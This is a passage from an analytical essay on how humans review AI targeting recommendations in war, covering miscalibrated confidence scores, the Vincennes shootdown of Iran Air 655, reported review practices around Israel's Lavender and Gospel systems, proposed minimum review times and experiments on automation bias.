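The overconfident Air Force program shows how far a score can differ from actual accuracy. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well in perfect conditions, but its performance collapsed when the sensor and viewing angle changed. Air Force Times quotes Major General Simpson as saying, "It was confidently wrong." A reviewer looking at the score would have had no warning that performance had dropped.

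Changed surroundings can ruin a calibrated score even if the camera stays the same. Suppose engineers calibrated the label "munitions transport" in an exercise where half the trucks carried munitions. On the roads around the mill, one truck in 20 does. If the trucks look the same in both places, a score of 94 per cent now corresponds to a probability of:

0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.06 × 19) = 0.45

The 19 is the number of other trucks that could set off a false match for every munitions truck. So a score that was accurate in the exercise is twice the actual probability at the mill.

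An average can also hide a weakness. If the software is right 99 per cent of the time by day and 69 per cent at night, and five in six images are taken by day, its overall accuracy is 94 per cent, but a reviewer looking at night images needs the night figure.

A less misleading display would replace the bare number with something like "Truck: right in 94 of 100 tests with this camera by day. Not tested at night. Cargo unknown." This would take perhaps five seconds longer to read, but it would direct the reviewer to the important question of what is in the crates.

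### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, displays and weapons, recorded the airliner correctly on tape, but the crew misidentified it.

The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). According to the tapes, the Airbus climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet and transmitted only a civilian identification code. The crew of the *Vincennes* thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between detection and the missile's impact. During that time the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, with a jammed gun and loose equipment sliding off the consoles as it turned.

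The F-14 identification started with a readout that checked aircraft codes. When an operator selected the airliner, its symbol moved across the display as the plane flew towards the ship, but the small zone from which the readout collected codes did not move with it. The zone stayed near Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used, for almost 90 seconds, and the readout probably picked up a military code from a plane on the ground. The operator reported a possible F-14, and a colleague tagged the airliner "F-14" on the large screens.

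The senior officers got their main picture of the battle from those four screens, each 42 inches square. The screens could show an aircraft's position, course, speed and tag, but not its live altitude. That figure appeared on a small text readout at each console, for whichever aircraft the user had selected. The captain had selected the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the air. His air-defence adviser could have seen on the readout in front of him that the plane was climbing, but he trusted the people shouting that it was coming down. One large screen showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. The airliner was inside the airway but more than three miles off its centre, and the captain counted this against it.

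One officer did notice the altitude rising. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Everyone could still see the tag after this brief spoken warning had passed. A tag could hold 24 characters, enough to show the doubt as "F-14 or airliner?"

Why the crew reported a descent is still disputed. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history for the US Navy, explains that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reassigned the old number to a Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, the answer he got was true of the jet, not the airliner. The US Department of Defense found no sign of the kind of track mix-up it looked for, and suspected stress or an operator who read out distance as altitude. But its timeline partly supports Cox. A minute or two before the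 launch, an operator briefly selected the aircraft numbered 4474, which was flying at 448 knots. The crew later gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when the tapes show about 380.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably hadn't settled the decision, because an attacker could also have been climbing. General Crist, the head of CENTCOM, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". The investigating officer, Rear Admiral Fogarty, concluded that the captain might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source.

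Puscas attributes the shootdown partly to over-trust in Aegis, while Bode and Watts note that others attribute it to under-trust, because the crew ignored correct data. Each explanation fits part of what happened, since the crew accepted a stray code that belonged to another aircraft and rejected a correct altitude.

Rejecting a machine's output is therefore not always the careful choice. Rejecting a recommendation to attack normally leaves the target unharmed, but rejecting a report that a plane is climbing and has a civilian code can kill everyone on board. A good screen should let the reviewer easily overrule a recommendation to attack and should make evidence against an attack difficult to miss.

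### Six possible remedies

Designers have proposed various ways to make reviewers think harder. The times below are rough estimates for a nomination like the truck, not measurements.

The software could show an *explanation* that lists its grounds: the truck is heavy, backs up to the loading door and uses a road that munitions trucks used last week. A reviewer can read this in half a minute, but every statement would also be true of a truck carrying flour, and a list of true statements can feel like proof. Explanations increase misplaced trust most easily when they are fluent and the reader cannot check them.

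Experiments outside the military support this. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with a program's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the program's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the answer and a confidence score. Targeting staff have more training and more at stake, so the size of the effect may differ. Puscas, writing about design, similarly worries that displays meant to explain an AI system add complexity, which can itself compromise control.

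A conversational assistant may be even riskier. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) warns that a human-like AI may increase bias, although some participants in its workshops on grading software wanted the AI to behave like a colleague with whom they could discuss decisions and share responsibility. For the truck, the most useful explanation is probably a plain one that names a source the reviewer can open, such as "cargo inferred from one intercepted call, 06:12". Listening to the call might take the reviewer three minutes.

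*Highlighting uncertainty* adds only a few seconds. After the Iran Air shootdown, Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested marking aircraft as ascending or descending. Either change could have shown the contradiction beside the F-14 tag. The same approach would place "last seen as a depot ten years ago" next to the mill's label. But software can only highlight doubts it can detect. The Air Force program, at 90 per cent confidence, would have highlighted nothing. If designers flag every small doubt, reviewers will soon stop reading the flags.

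Another option is to ask the reviewer for *a judgement before the recommendation appears*. The reviewer sees the image and the map without the label, records what the vehicle seems to be and what evidence would settle it, and only then sees the software's answer. This might take one or two minutes. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before they accepted advice, using a task about choosing healthier ingredients. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. An army that lets its users choose the interface may therefore end up with a less effective one.

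The *Vincennes* incident is a reason to take the idea seriously. After the crew heard "F-14", at least one operator seems to have distorted later data to fit that identification, which investigators called "scenario fulfillment". But reviewers who see only nominated vehicles know before they start that the software has classified each one as a target. Mixing in ordinary traffic would make their first judgement more genuine, though it would also give them more screens to review.

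*Requiring a reason* takes 15 to 30 seconds and is less effective than it sounds. Fogarty listed 16 grounds for the *Vincennes* captain's decision to fire, including the recent movement of Iranian fighters and the lack of any reply to radio warnings. Several were mistaken, and several fitted an airliner just as well, but the captain could still have used them to meet a requirement to give a reason. A better question for the approver is "What is the best evidence against this attack, and how did you check it?" Designers should not demand a reason only from people who refuse, because that makes refusing slightly harder than approving.

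Unlike the others, *independent raw evidence* can give the reviewer new information. Bode and Watts quote the manufacturer of Crotale, a French air-defence system, on the value of supplementing radar with an infrared camera, which can show whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Fogarty considered visual identification the only positive way to tell airliners from hostile aircraft, but the Navy had too few planes in the Gulf to do it continuously. For the truck, a second camera would help little if it showed the same roof. A phone call to the baker, or a source inside the mill, would test the claim about the cargo, but that could take five minutes or half a day.

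A *second reviewer* adds little delay if both work at the same time, but doubles the staff needed. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 per cent of wrong nominations. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and simply follows it half the time, the pair misses:

0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.195

The second reviewer would then add only half the benefit of an independent one, and the pair would miss more than twice as many errors as two independent reviewers.

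On the day of the shootdown, the task force commander agreed that the *Vincennes* could engage after warning the aircraft. He was in effect a second reviewer, but he had no usable live data link and could not check what the ship told him. A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, shared data with the *Vincennes* and was better placed to check. According to Cox, its captain concluded that the plane was an airliner but did not pass this on, because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture. The investigation records only that he judged the plane not to be a threat. Either conclusion would have been worth reporting to the *Vincennes*. A second reviewer needs to see the raw evidence, decide before learning the first reviewer's decision, and have the power to stop the attack without anyone else's agreement.

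If there is time to add only one thing about the truck, the best choice is evidence about its cargo. If nobody can get that evidence, having the reviewer record a judgement first is more promising than adding another paragraph of explanation. Highlighting known gaps is easy enough to do every time.

### A control for refusing

All of this helps only if a reviewer with doubts can act on them at once. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, so the two buttons should be the same size and equally easy to reach, with neither preselected, and a refusal should take effect on one press. The system can ask for a reason afterwards. It should also apply the refusal to the target, so that nobody can send it to a reviewer more likely to approve it without new evidence.

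The veto button has to stay in the same place from the moment the nomination appears until it can no longer stop the attack. Before approval, pressing it blocks the attack. After approval it withdraws permission, and after launch it sends the abort. Reviewers should not have to remember which stage the attack has reached or find a different menu for each. Once the missile is flying, the screen should show how long an abort remains possible, based on the missile's actual position and the delay on the link. The button must also work if the explanation panel freezes or the map is still loading.

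The reviewer also needs confirmation that the weapon has carried out a stop command. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) calls for interfaces that promptly report changes in a system's state and have simple emergency controls. A single "cancelled" label would not show whether the weapon had stopped or the command had only been sent. The screen should show when the reviewer pressed the button, when the weapon received the command and when it was safe or had turned away. If no confirmation arrives within a second or two, the system should keep sending the command, sound an alarm and open a line to the crew.

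Finally, reviewers should be able to pause a whole class of nominations. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) includes deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the controls on a weapon, but reviewers may hesitate to switch off everything because of one bad label. A narrower pause could cover every nomination with the same data source, label, sensor or software version. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the system has been labelling flour trucks as munitions transports since an update, and 30 such nominations are waiting. Refusing one leaves 29 for colleagues who may not know about the fault.

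The pause should also apply to nominations already on other screens and withdraw approvals that depend on the fault. For weapons in flight, the screen should list those that someone can still divert, with an abort control beside each. Missile defence needs a separate rule, because pausing a whole class there could leave people unprotected within seconds. For trucks, any reviewer should be able to start a pause alone, but lifting it should take two people, one of whom has checked the fault and signed the result.

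## Time available for review

A reviewer needs time to open the source files, listen to an intercepted call and phone the baker. How much time they have depends partly on how fast the target or the weapon is moving, and partly on how many nominations the army expects one person to review in a day.

### Seconds for one target

The time available for review is the interval between detection and the deadline for a stop to take effect, minus the time needed for the software to process the data, for the nomination to reach the reviewer's screen, and for the stop to take effect.

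Suppose a battery of guns protects a base, and its radar detects an object flying towards it. A stop must take effect within 40 seconds of detection, because after that the guns will have fired. The software takes 15 seconds to classify the object, the network takes five to deliver the result, and a stop command takes three to reach the guns and lock them. The reviewer has:

40 − 15 − 5 − 3 = 17 seconds

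If four objects appear at once and one reviewer must judge them all, the reviewer has an average of 4.25 seconds for each, assuming no time is lost switching between them. If each of the three switches takes a second, the average falls to 3.5 seconds. The reviewer might do better to spend most of the time on the one object that could be an airliner, but would need to know which one that was before studying any of them.

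Engineers can give the reviewer more time by shortening the other terms. Halving the processing time gives the reviewer 24.5 seconds instead of 17, and a radar that detects the object earlier may add more. The reviewer cannot lengthen the interval once the object is on its way.

The decision to strike the truck at the mill has no such fixed deadline. The reviewer has as long as the truck stays put and a drone can watch it, which might be an hour, but a commander can still tell the reviewer to decide in two minutes.

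### A day's workload

Reviewing 100 nominations a day takes 33 minutes at 20 seconds each, or 50 hours at 30 minutes each. If each reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, an army needs nine reviewers to spend 30 minutes on each nomination, and 17 if a second reviewer checks every nomination independently.

Suppose the army has only two reviewers. With 100 nominations a day, they have just over seven minutes for each. If better software triples the number of nominations while the trucks move no faster than before, they have less than two and a half minutes for each.

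Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish between these two shortages of time in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. The gun crew's shortage is inherent, because it comes from the physical speed of the threat. The two reviewers face induced time pressure, which comes from orders, quotas or workload.

A rough way to tell physical from induced time pressure is to ask what would happen if the reviewer took another hour. The pressure is physical if a missile would hit the base, and induced if the target list would be late. The army could relieve induced pressure by adding reviewers or nominating fewer targets. Some cases are mixed. A drone running out of fuel sets a real deadline, but the commander could have avoided it by sending a second drone.

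### A thousand decisions an hour

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, reports that US Army leaders hope to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" on targets in one hour. This is a goal rather than a measured rate, and it includes decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them.

A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. But people can work in parallel, and the corps had about 20 in its targeting cell. If all 20 reviewed nominations, each person would have:

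(20 × 3,600) ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds per decision

If only five of the 20 team members had the authority to approve a strike, they would have 18 seconds for each decision. But many dismissals may be easy. If 900 of the 1,000 decisions took 30 seconds each, the full team could spend seven and a half minutes on each of the other 100. So the same hourly rate can allow fairly careful review or almost none, depending on how many decisions are easy and how many people share them.

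Spending half an hour on every decision would require 500 reviewers working at the same time. The Iraq war cell whose performance the 20 people matched had more than 2,000 staff, so an army that saves that many jobs could move a quarter of them to reviewing decisions.

Some in Washington already worry that human review is falling behind AI targeting. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

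### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known accounts of induced time pressure come from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They concern the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which nominates buildings and other sites as targets, and Lavender, which reportedly scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most of what the public knows about how reviewers used these systems comes from unnamed soldiers, and the Israeli military disputes much of it.

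*‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, quotes a source who had worked in the Israeli army's targeting division. The source said there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while a new system produced 100 a day during the 11-day war of 2021.

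+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that it had judged Hamas membership correctly in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer identified as B. described reviewing dozens of targets a day, spending 20 seconds on each just to confirm that the target was a man. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human". B. also said that superiors shouted for more targets, and that the army lowered the threshold for attack on days when too few people scored high enough.

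At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the day, B. had time for longer checks, so the 20 seconds reflected what the army asked for. Spending longer confirming that a target was male would not have helped, because men flagged by mistake would still pass. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a militant's old phone.

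If the reported 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 people whom, according to B., Lavender had marked at its peak, then 3,700 of them did not belong to the group. The true error rate could be higher, because lowering the threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, and the sample may not have included them. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. The IDF said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one, and called the system in question "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm case by case.

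In December 2024, The Washington Post reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, so the quickest check was still nine times as long as B.'s. But people familiar with the work also said that the army had relaxed its rules. Before the war, a prediction from Lavender had to be confirmed by two pieces of human-derived intelligence. The army cut this to one at the outset, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any. One source said that at certain times the only required check was that the target was male.

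Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Post's reporting in calling the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. The first claim goes a little too far, since the Post's own source described the male-only check. Review times seem more likely to have varied greatly between units and over time, with B.'s 20 seconds near the short end. The second claim fits induced time pressure well, because a commander who requires only one piece of evidence, or none, has also largely decided how long a review will last.

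In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) finds the accounts of the IDF and the unnamed officers partly consistent. A directive can require an independent examination that a busy unit skips. The IDF's statement that no system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the accounts of the three people who described Lavender's scores to the Post. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems, but concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

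Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the Israeli military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A soldier gave the Post an example of how such approximations can save time. The soldier's unit had orders to estimate how many civilians were in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast with the number of people who normally lived in the district. If it estimated a building's occupancy at 25 per cent or less, it showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method missed anyone whose phone was off and children who had no phone.

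The soldier said that without the software, the army might have phoned people to see if they were at home, which would have been more accurate but much slower. If each building had ten households and each call took three minutes, the calls would have taken 25 hours, or one day's work for five people.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that the practice +972 reported, of skipping such checks, breaches the duty of precaution. They add that an army that knows about a tenth of its targets are wrong accepts the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it is not allowed to attack. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because every method of choosing targets produces some mistakes, and an army that has measured its error rate is no worse than one that has never tried. If the accounts are true, the stronger charge is that the army skipped checks it had time to make.

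### Whether faster software gives people more time

Supporters of these systems expect them to relieve time pressure. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, while people still make the final decisions. He did not say how long those decisions should take. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote his statement at the start of *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military decision-making.

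There is a good case for faster processing. CSIS recounts that before Maven, American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone watching the footage. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images. Some unwatched footage may show children arriving at a building that a database lists as a barracks. A former Israeli military leader told the Post that image recognition had cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

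Faster data gathering gives analysts more time to think about each target unless the number of targets rises enough to use up the time saved. Drew Cukor estimated that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data. If a target took 30 minutes, that left about one minute for analysis. If software now gathers the data in one minute, the analyst can spend 29 minutes thinking about the target. But if the army also demands 15 times as many targets, each gets two minutes in total, and the analyst again has only one minute to think.

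Kochavi's figures imply a much larger increase. Going from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is a 730-fold rise for as long as the higher rate lasts. If software did 97 per cent of the work on each target, the remaining 3 per cent would still add up to about 22 times the old workload:

0.03 × 730 = 21.9

Cukor's percentages describe American analysts, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that an army can automate nearly all of the work and still need many more people to keep the same standard of review.

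Amoroso and colleagues doubt that the time is really saved, even when the number of decisions stays the same. Their example is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically hits less than 30 minutes after launch. Advocates hope that AI could recognise a launch sooner and so leave a country's leaders more of that time, but the leaders would then have to check the AI's answer, which also takes time.

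Accuracy in tests is an average, so a leader cannot use it to judge whether today's alarm is genuine. Suppose the software raises one false alarm every ten years and a real attack comes once every thousand years. Then 100 of every 101 alarms are false, even though the software gives the right answer on nearly every day. AI can also make mistakes that no person would make, so experienced officers may not be able to tell which alarms look odd. People often cannot see how a machine-learning system reached its answer, so understanding its reasons takes even longer.

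The net gain is the time saved minus the extra time spent checking. If the software saves four minutes and the extra checks take six, the leaders are two minutes worse off.

Human analysis is slower and also needs checking, because people make mistakes, so only the extra checking that a machine's output requires counts against the time it saves. Amoroso and colleagues do not measure the time saved or the extra checking time, so their argument shows that the gain could vanish, but not that it usually will. Checking can also be quick if it uses an independent source, such as ground radar to compare with satellite data. Still, an army that advertises time savings should also measure how long the checking takes.

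For conventional targeting, Amoroso and colleagues suggest designing systems to slow down where people have to make high-stakes judgements, but they do not say by how much.

### A five-second minimum

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack that follows. The group wants Congress to make this a legal minimum for attacks on people and on "platforms", such as ships and vehicles. Commanders could require more time, for instance where there are many civilians.

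The rule would not apply to defences against incoming munitions. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles from rockets and anti-tank missiles, have to act within milliseconds, and C-RAM has seconds. Commanders could also waive the minimum review time for operational need.

Most of the evidence for the lower limit comes from studies of people taking back control of self-driving cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form even a minimal picture of what was happening, and their understanding kept improving appreciably until about seven seconds. This is decent evidence about how long people need to take in a scene, but a reviewer may also need to know things that aren't visible. Five seconds may be enough to notice a bus, but not to find out what is in the crates on a truck.

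The upper limit is based on combat identification research, which found that people identified forces much less well when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. The group treats this as a sign that waiting can become harmful, but late data is different from a longer review. A truck driving at 45 kilometres an hour covers 125 metres in ten seconds, so a reviewer with an old position may look at the wrong vehicle. If the position updates stay live, the reviewer can take ten minutes and still know where the truck is. The finding is a reason to keep position data current, but it gives little basis for deciding how long a review should last.

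Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites the Tornado shootdown of 2003, and puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds. The official British figure is about a minute. If that is right, 12 times the proposed five-second minimum did not prevent the shootdown. The group accepts that the case does not prove five seconds would have helped.

The proposal's biggest weakness is that the minimum review time can pass without anybody paying attention. If four recommendations arrive together, all four can meet the five-second minimum at once, even though one reviewer has had an average of only 1.25 seconds for each. B.'s 20-second checks would comply, as they were four times as long as the minimum. The rule as described would also allow a five-second veto window.

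The waiver is also a problem because the commander pressing for more targets may be the one who can suspend the minimum review time. Congress could make waivers expire after a few hours and require a written reason for each. The records would at least show how often commanders used waivers.

The minimum would hinder most attacks on ground targets very little, and it would rule out a system that strikes the instant it makes a recommendation. It could also stop someone from approving a strike by reflex. But for non-urgent attacks, a better minimum would be based on how long a reviewer's checks take. For the truck, reading the grounds for the nomination, listening to the intercepted call and phoning the baker might take eight and a half minutes, about a hundred times the proposed minimum. The army should start counting when a reviewer opens the nomination, and count the reviewer's time toward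 only one nomination at a time.

### When the enemy is faster

A common objection to any delay is that the enemy may not delay its own attacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that a five-second minimum could put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attacked at machine speed. It replies that existing systems already involve delays, such as slow data links, and that even Patriot and Aegis leave their supervisors a few seconds to intervene. These examples show that forces can operate with some delay, but not that adding more would be harmless.

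Amoroso and colleagues write that the fear of falling behind is part of the problem and already influences the doctrines of leading military powers. If both sides cut their reviews from a minute to ten seconds, neither gains an advantage and both make more mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues would like a treaty on human control of decision-support systems, or national rules if states cannot agree on one. Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify because inspectors could not easily tell how long an officer had looked at a screen.

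The objection is strongest for missile defence. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers 3.5 kilometres in five seconds. The gun crew with 17 seconds and four incoming objects could not give each object five seconds of attention, because that would take 20 seconds. Here people have to do most of their thinking beforehand, when they decide where and when the guns may fire automatically.

The argument that there is too little time for review is weakest for planned strikes on fixed sites, such as the school building in Minab. Reviewers can finish their work weeks before launch. This is true even when a military strikes many targets at once, which has military value because it gives the enemy less time to hide its launchers or move its commanders.

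Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, made the pro-Israel argument in the Post that the faster Israel destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. That could be true if the targets are right, but a wrong strike uses up a weapon and leaves the enemy's capabilities intact. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but, he thought, not its quality.

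Mobile targets fall in between, and for them an army can estimate what a delay would cost. Suppose trucks like the one at the mill stay for an hour on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The probability that a truck has gone after t minutes is:

1 − e^(−t/60)

That is about 0.1 per cent after five seconds, 8 per cent after five minutes and 39 per cent after half an hour. Suppose also that half the trucks carry rockets and half carry flour, and that the baker always answers the phone and knows which is which. If the army attacks 100 trucks without calling, it destroys 50 rocket trucks and 50 flour trucks. If it makes a five-minute call each time, it spares all 50 flour trucks and loses about four rocket trucks, some of which it may find again later.

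## How well people detect and reject wrong recommendations

The calculation about the 100 trucks assumed a reviewer who always makes the phone call and acts on the answer. But some real reviewers will approve a strike on a flour truck even when the evidence against it is on their screen, and some will refuse a strike on a rocket truck that the software has labelled correctly.

One person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion in a single shift. Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation when available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine gave no alert. Approving the flour truck would be an example. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's recommendation when it is right, and refusing the rocket truck could be an example.

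### Why a refusal rate is not enough

Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer refuses 5 per cent of the 900 right ones, which is 45, and catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 925 approvals, of which 70 are wrong:

70 ÷ 925 = 7.6 per cent

If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones instead, there are 865 approvals and only 10 are wrong:

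10 ÷ 865 = 1.2 per cent

Without a reviewer, 10 per cent of the attacks would be wrong, so the reviewer who catches 30 per cent of these helps only a little.

An army usually doesn't know which nominations were wrong, but it does know how many its reviewers refused. It may be tempted to treat a high refusal rate as proof that they are paying attention. Four invented reviewers, each with the same 1,000 nominations, show why that doesn't work:

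| Reviewer | Wrong nominations refused | Right nominations refused | Refusal rate | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 13.5% | 1.2% |
| Suspicious | 30 of 100 | 105 of 900 | 13.5% | 8.1% |
| Precise | 75 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Hasty | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 7.5% | 7.6% |

The suspicious and attentive reviewers refuse equally often, but the suspicious one lets through seven times as many wrong nominations. The precise reviewer refuses no more often than the hasty one, yet lets through little more than a third as many wrong nominations. Refusal rates alone therefore can't distinguish these reviewers. Experimenters can tell them apart because they plant the errors themselves and so know which nominations were wrong.

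### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

All participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or to an adversary, based on the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most trials, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The experimenters presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.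 Each adviser was wrong half the time.

Kahn and colleagues' main analysis covers AI advice on the five easier pictures, where people could check the advice against what they saw. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent.

These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because each is a share of all the trials counted (516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians), and the advice was right in about half of those. In trials with wrong advice, the probability of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. Both probabilities are about twice the earlier percentages, but cadets still did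 much better.

The figures for rejecting correct advice need more caution. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, the analysis counts 229 of those 258 trials as rejections, or almost nine in ten. The count probably includes many trials in which cadets had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change, since it is hard to believe that they distrusted the AI that much. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that cadets resist wrong advice better than civilians do, but weak evidence that either group is averse to algorithms.

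The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped, but in their statistical model, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets were also better at the task, with an average practice score of 77 per cent against 52 per cent for the civilians. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. Selection, discipline and motivation are other possible explanations.

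The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was "extensively" tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. The cadets' habit looks useful, but it couldn't help in this experiment because the experimenters had made both kinds of adviser equally unreliable. In an army it would help to the extent that the tests resembled the war, and the Air Force program that was right a quarter of the time had done well under test conditions.

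The cadets changed their answers about as often on advice from a human analyst as on advice from an AI (6.1 and 6.5 per cent). Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary deference people show to a confident colleague.

The experiment has other limits. Cadets are future officers with little experience, and recognising the shape of a wing is much simpler than working out what a truck is carrying. The experiment also could not measure missed alerts, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. They are right about recognising aircraft, but people's readiness to believe an AI may well have changed.

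### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Japan. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China included only city residents.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then level off as people learned more about it, and their results broadly matched this. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with shallow knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said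 to be also made a difference.

If the curve applies to soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make a wary reviewer overconfident. But the study compared different people at one moment and didn't follow anyone through a course, so it cannot show that teaching causes the change. It also included few true experts. According to Kahn and colleagues, only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's questions about AI correctly. An army should therefore check whether its course makes reviewers better at catching errors.

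### When people cannot check the advice

In the West Point experiment, the aircraft's visible features could show whether a recommendation was correct. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) removed that check in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* and found far more deference to the recommendations.

The experiment simulated a series of drone missions. In each of 12 trials, eight aerial pictures flashed for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, the participant answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its advice was random. To make them take the task seriously, the experimenters showed them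 pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike can do.

| Measure | First experiment: 135 students in a laboratory | Second experiment: 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

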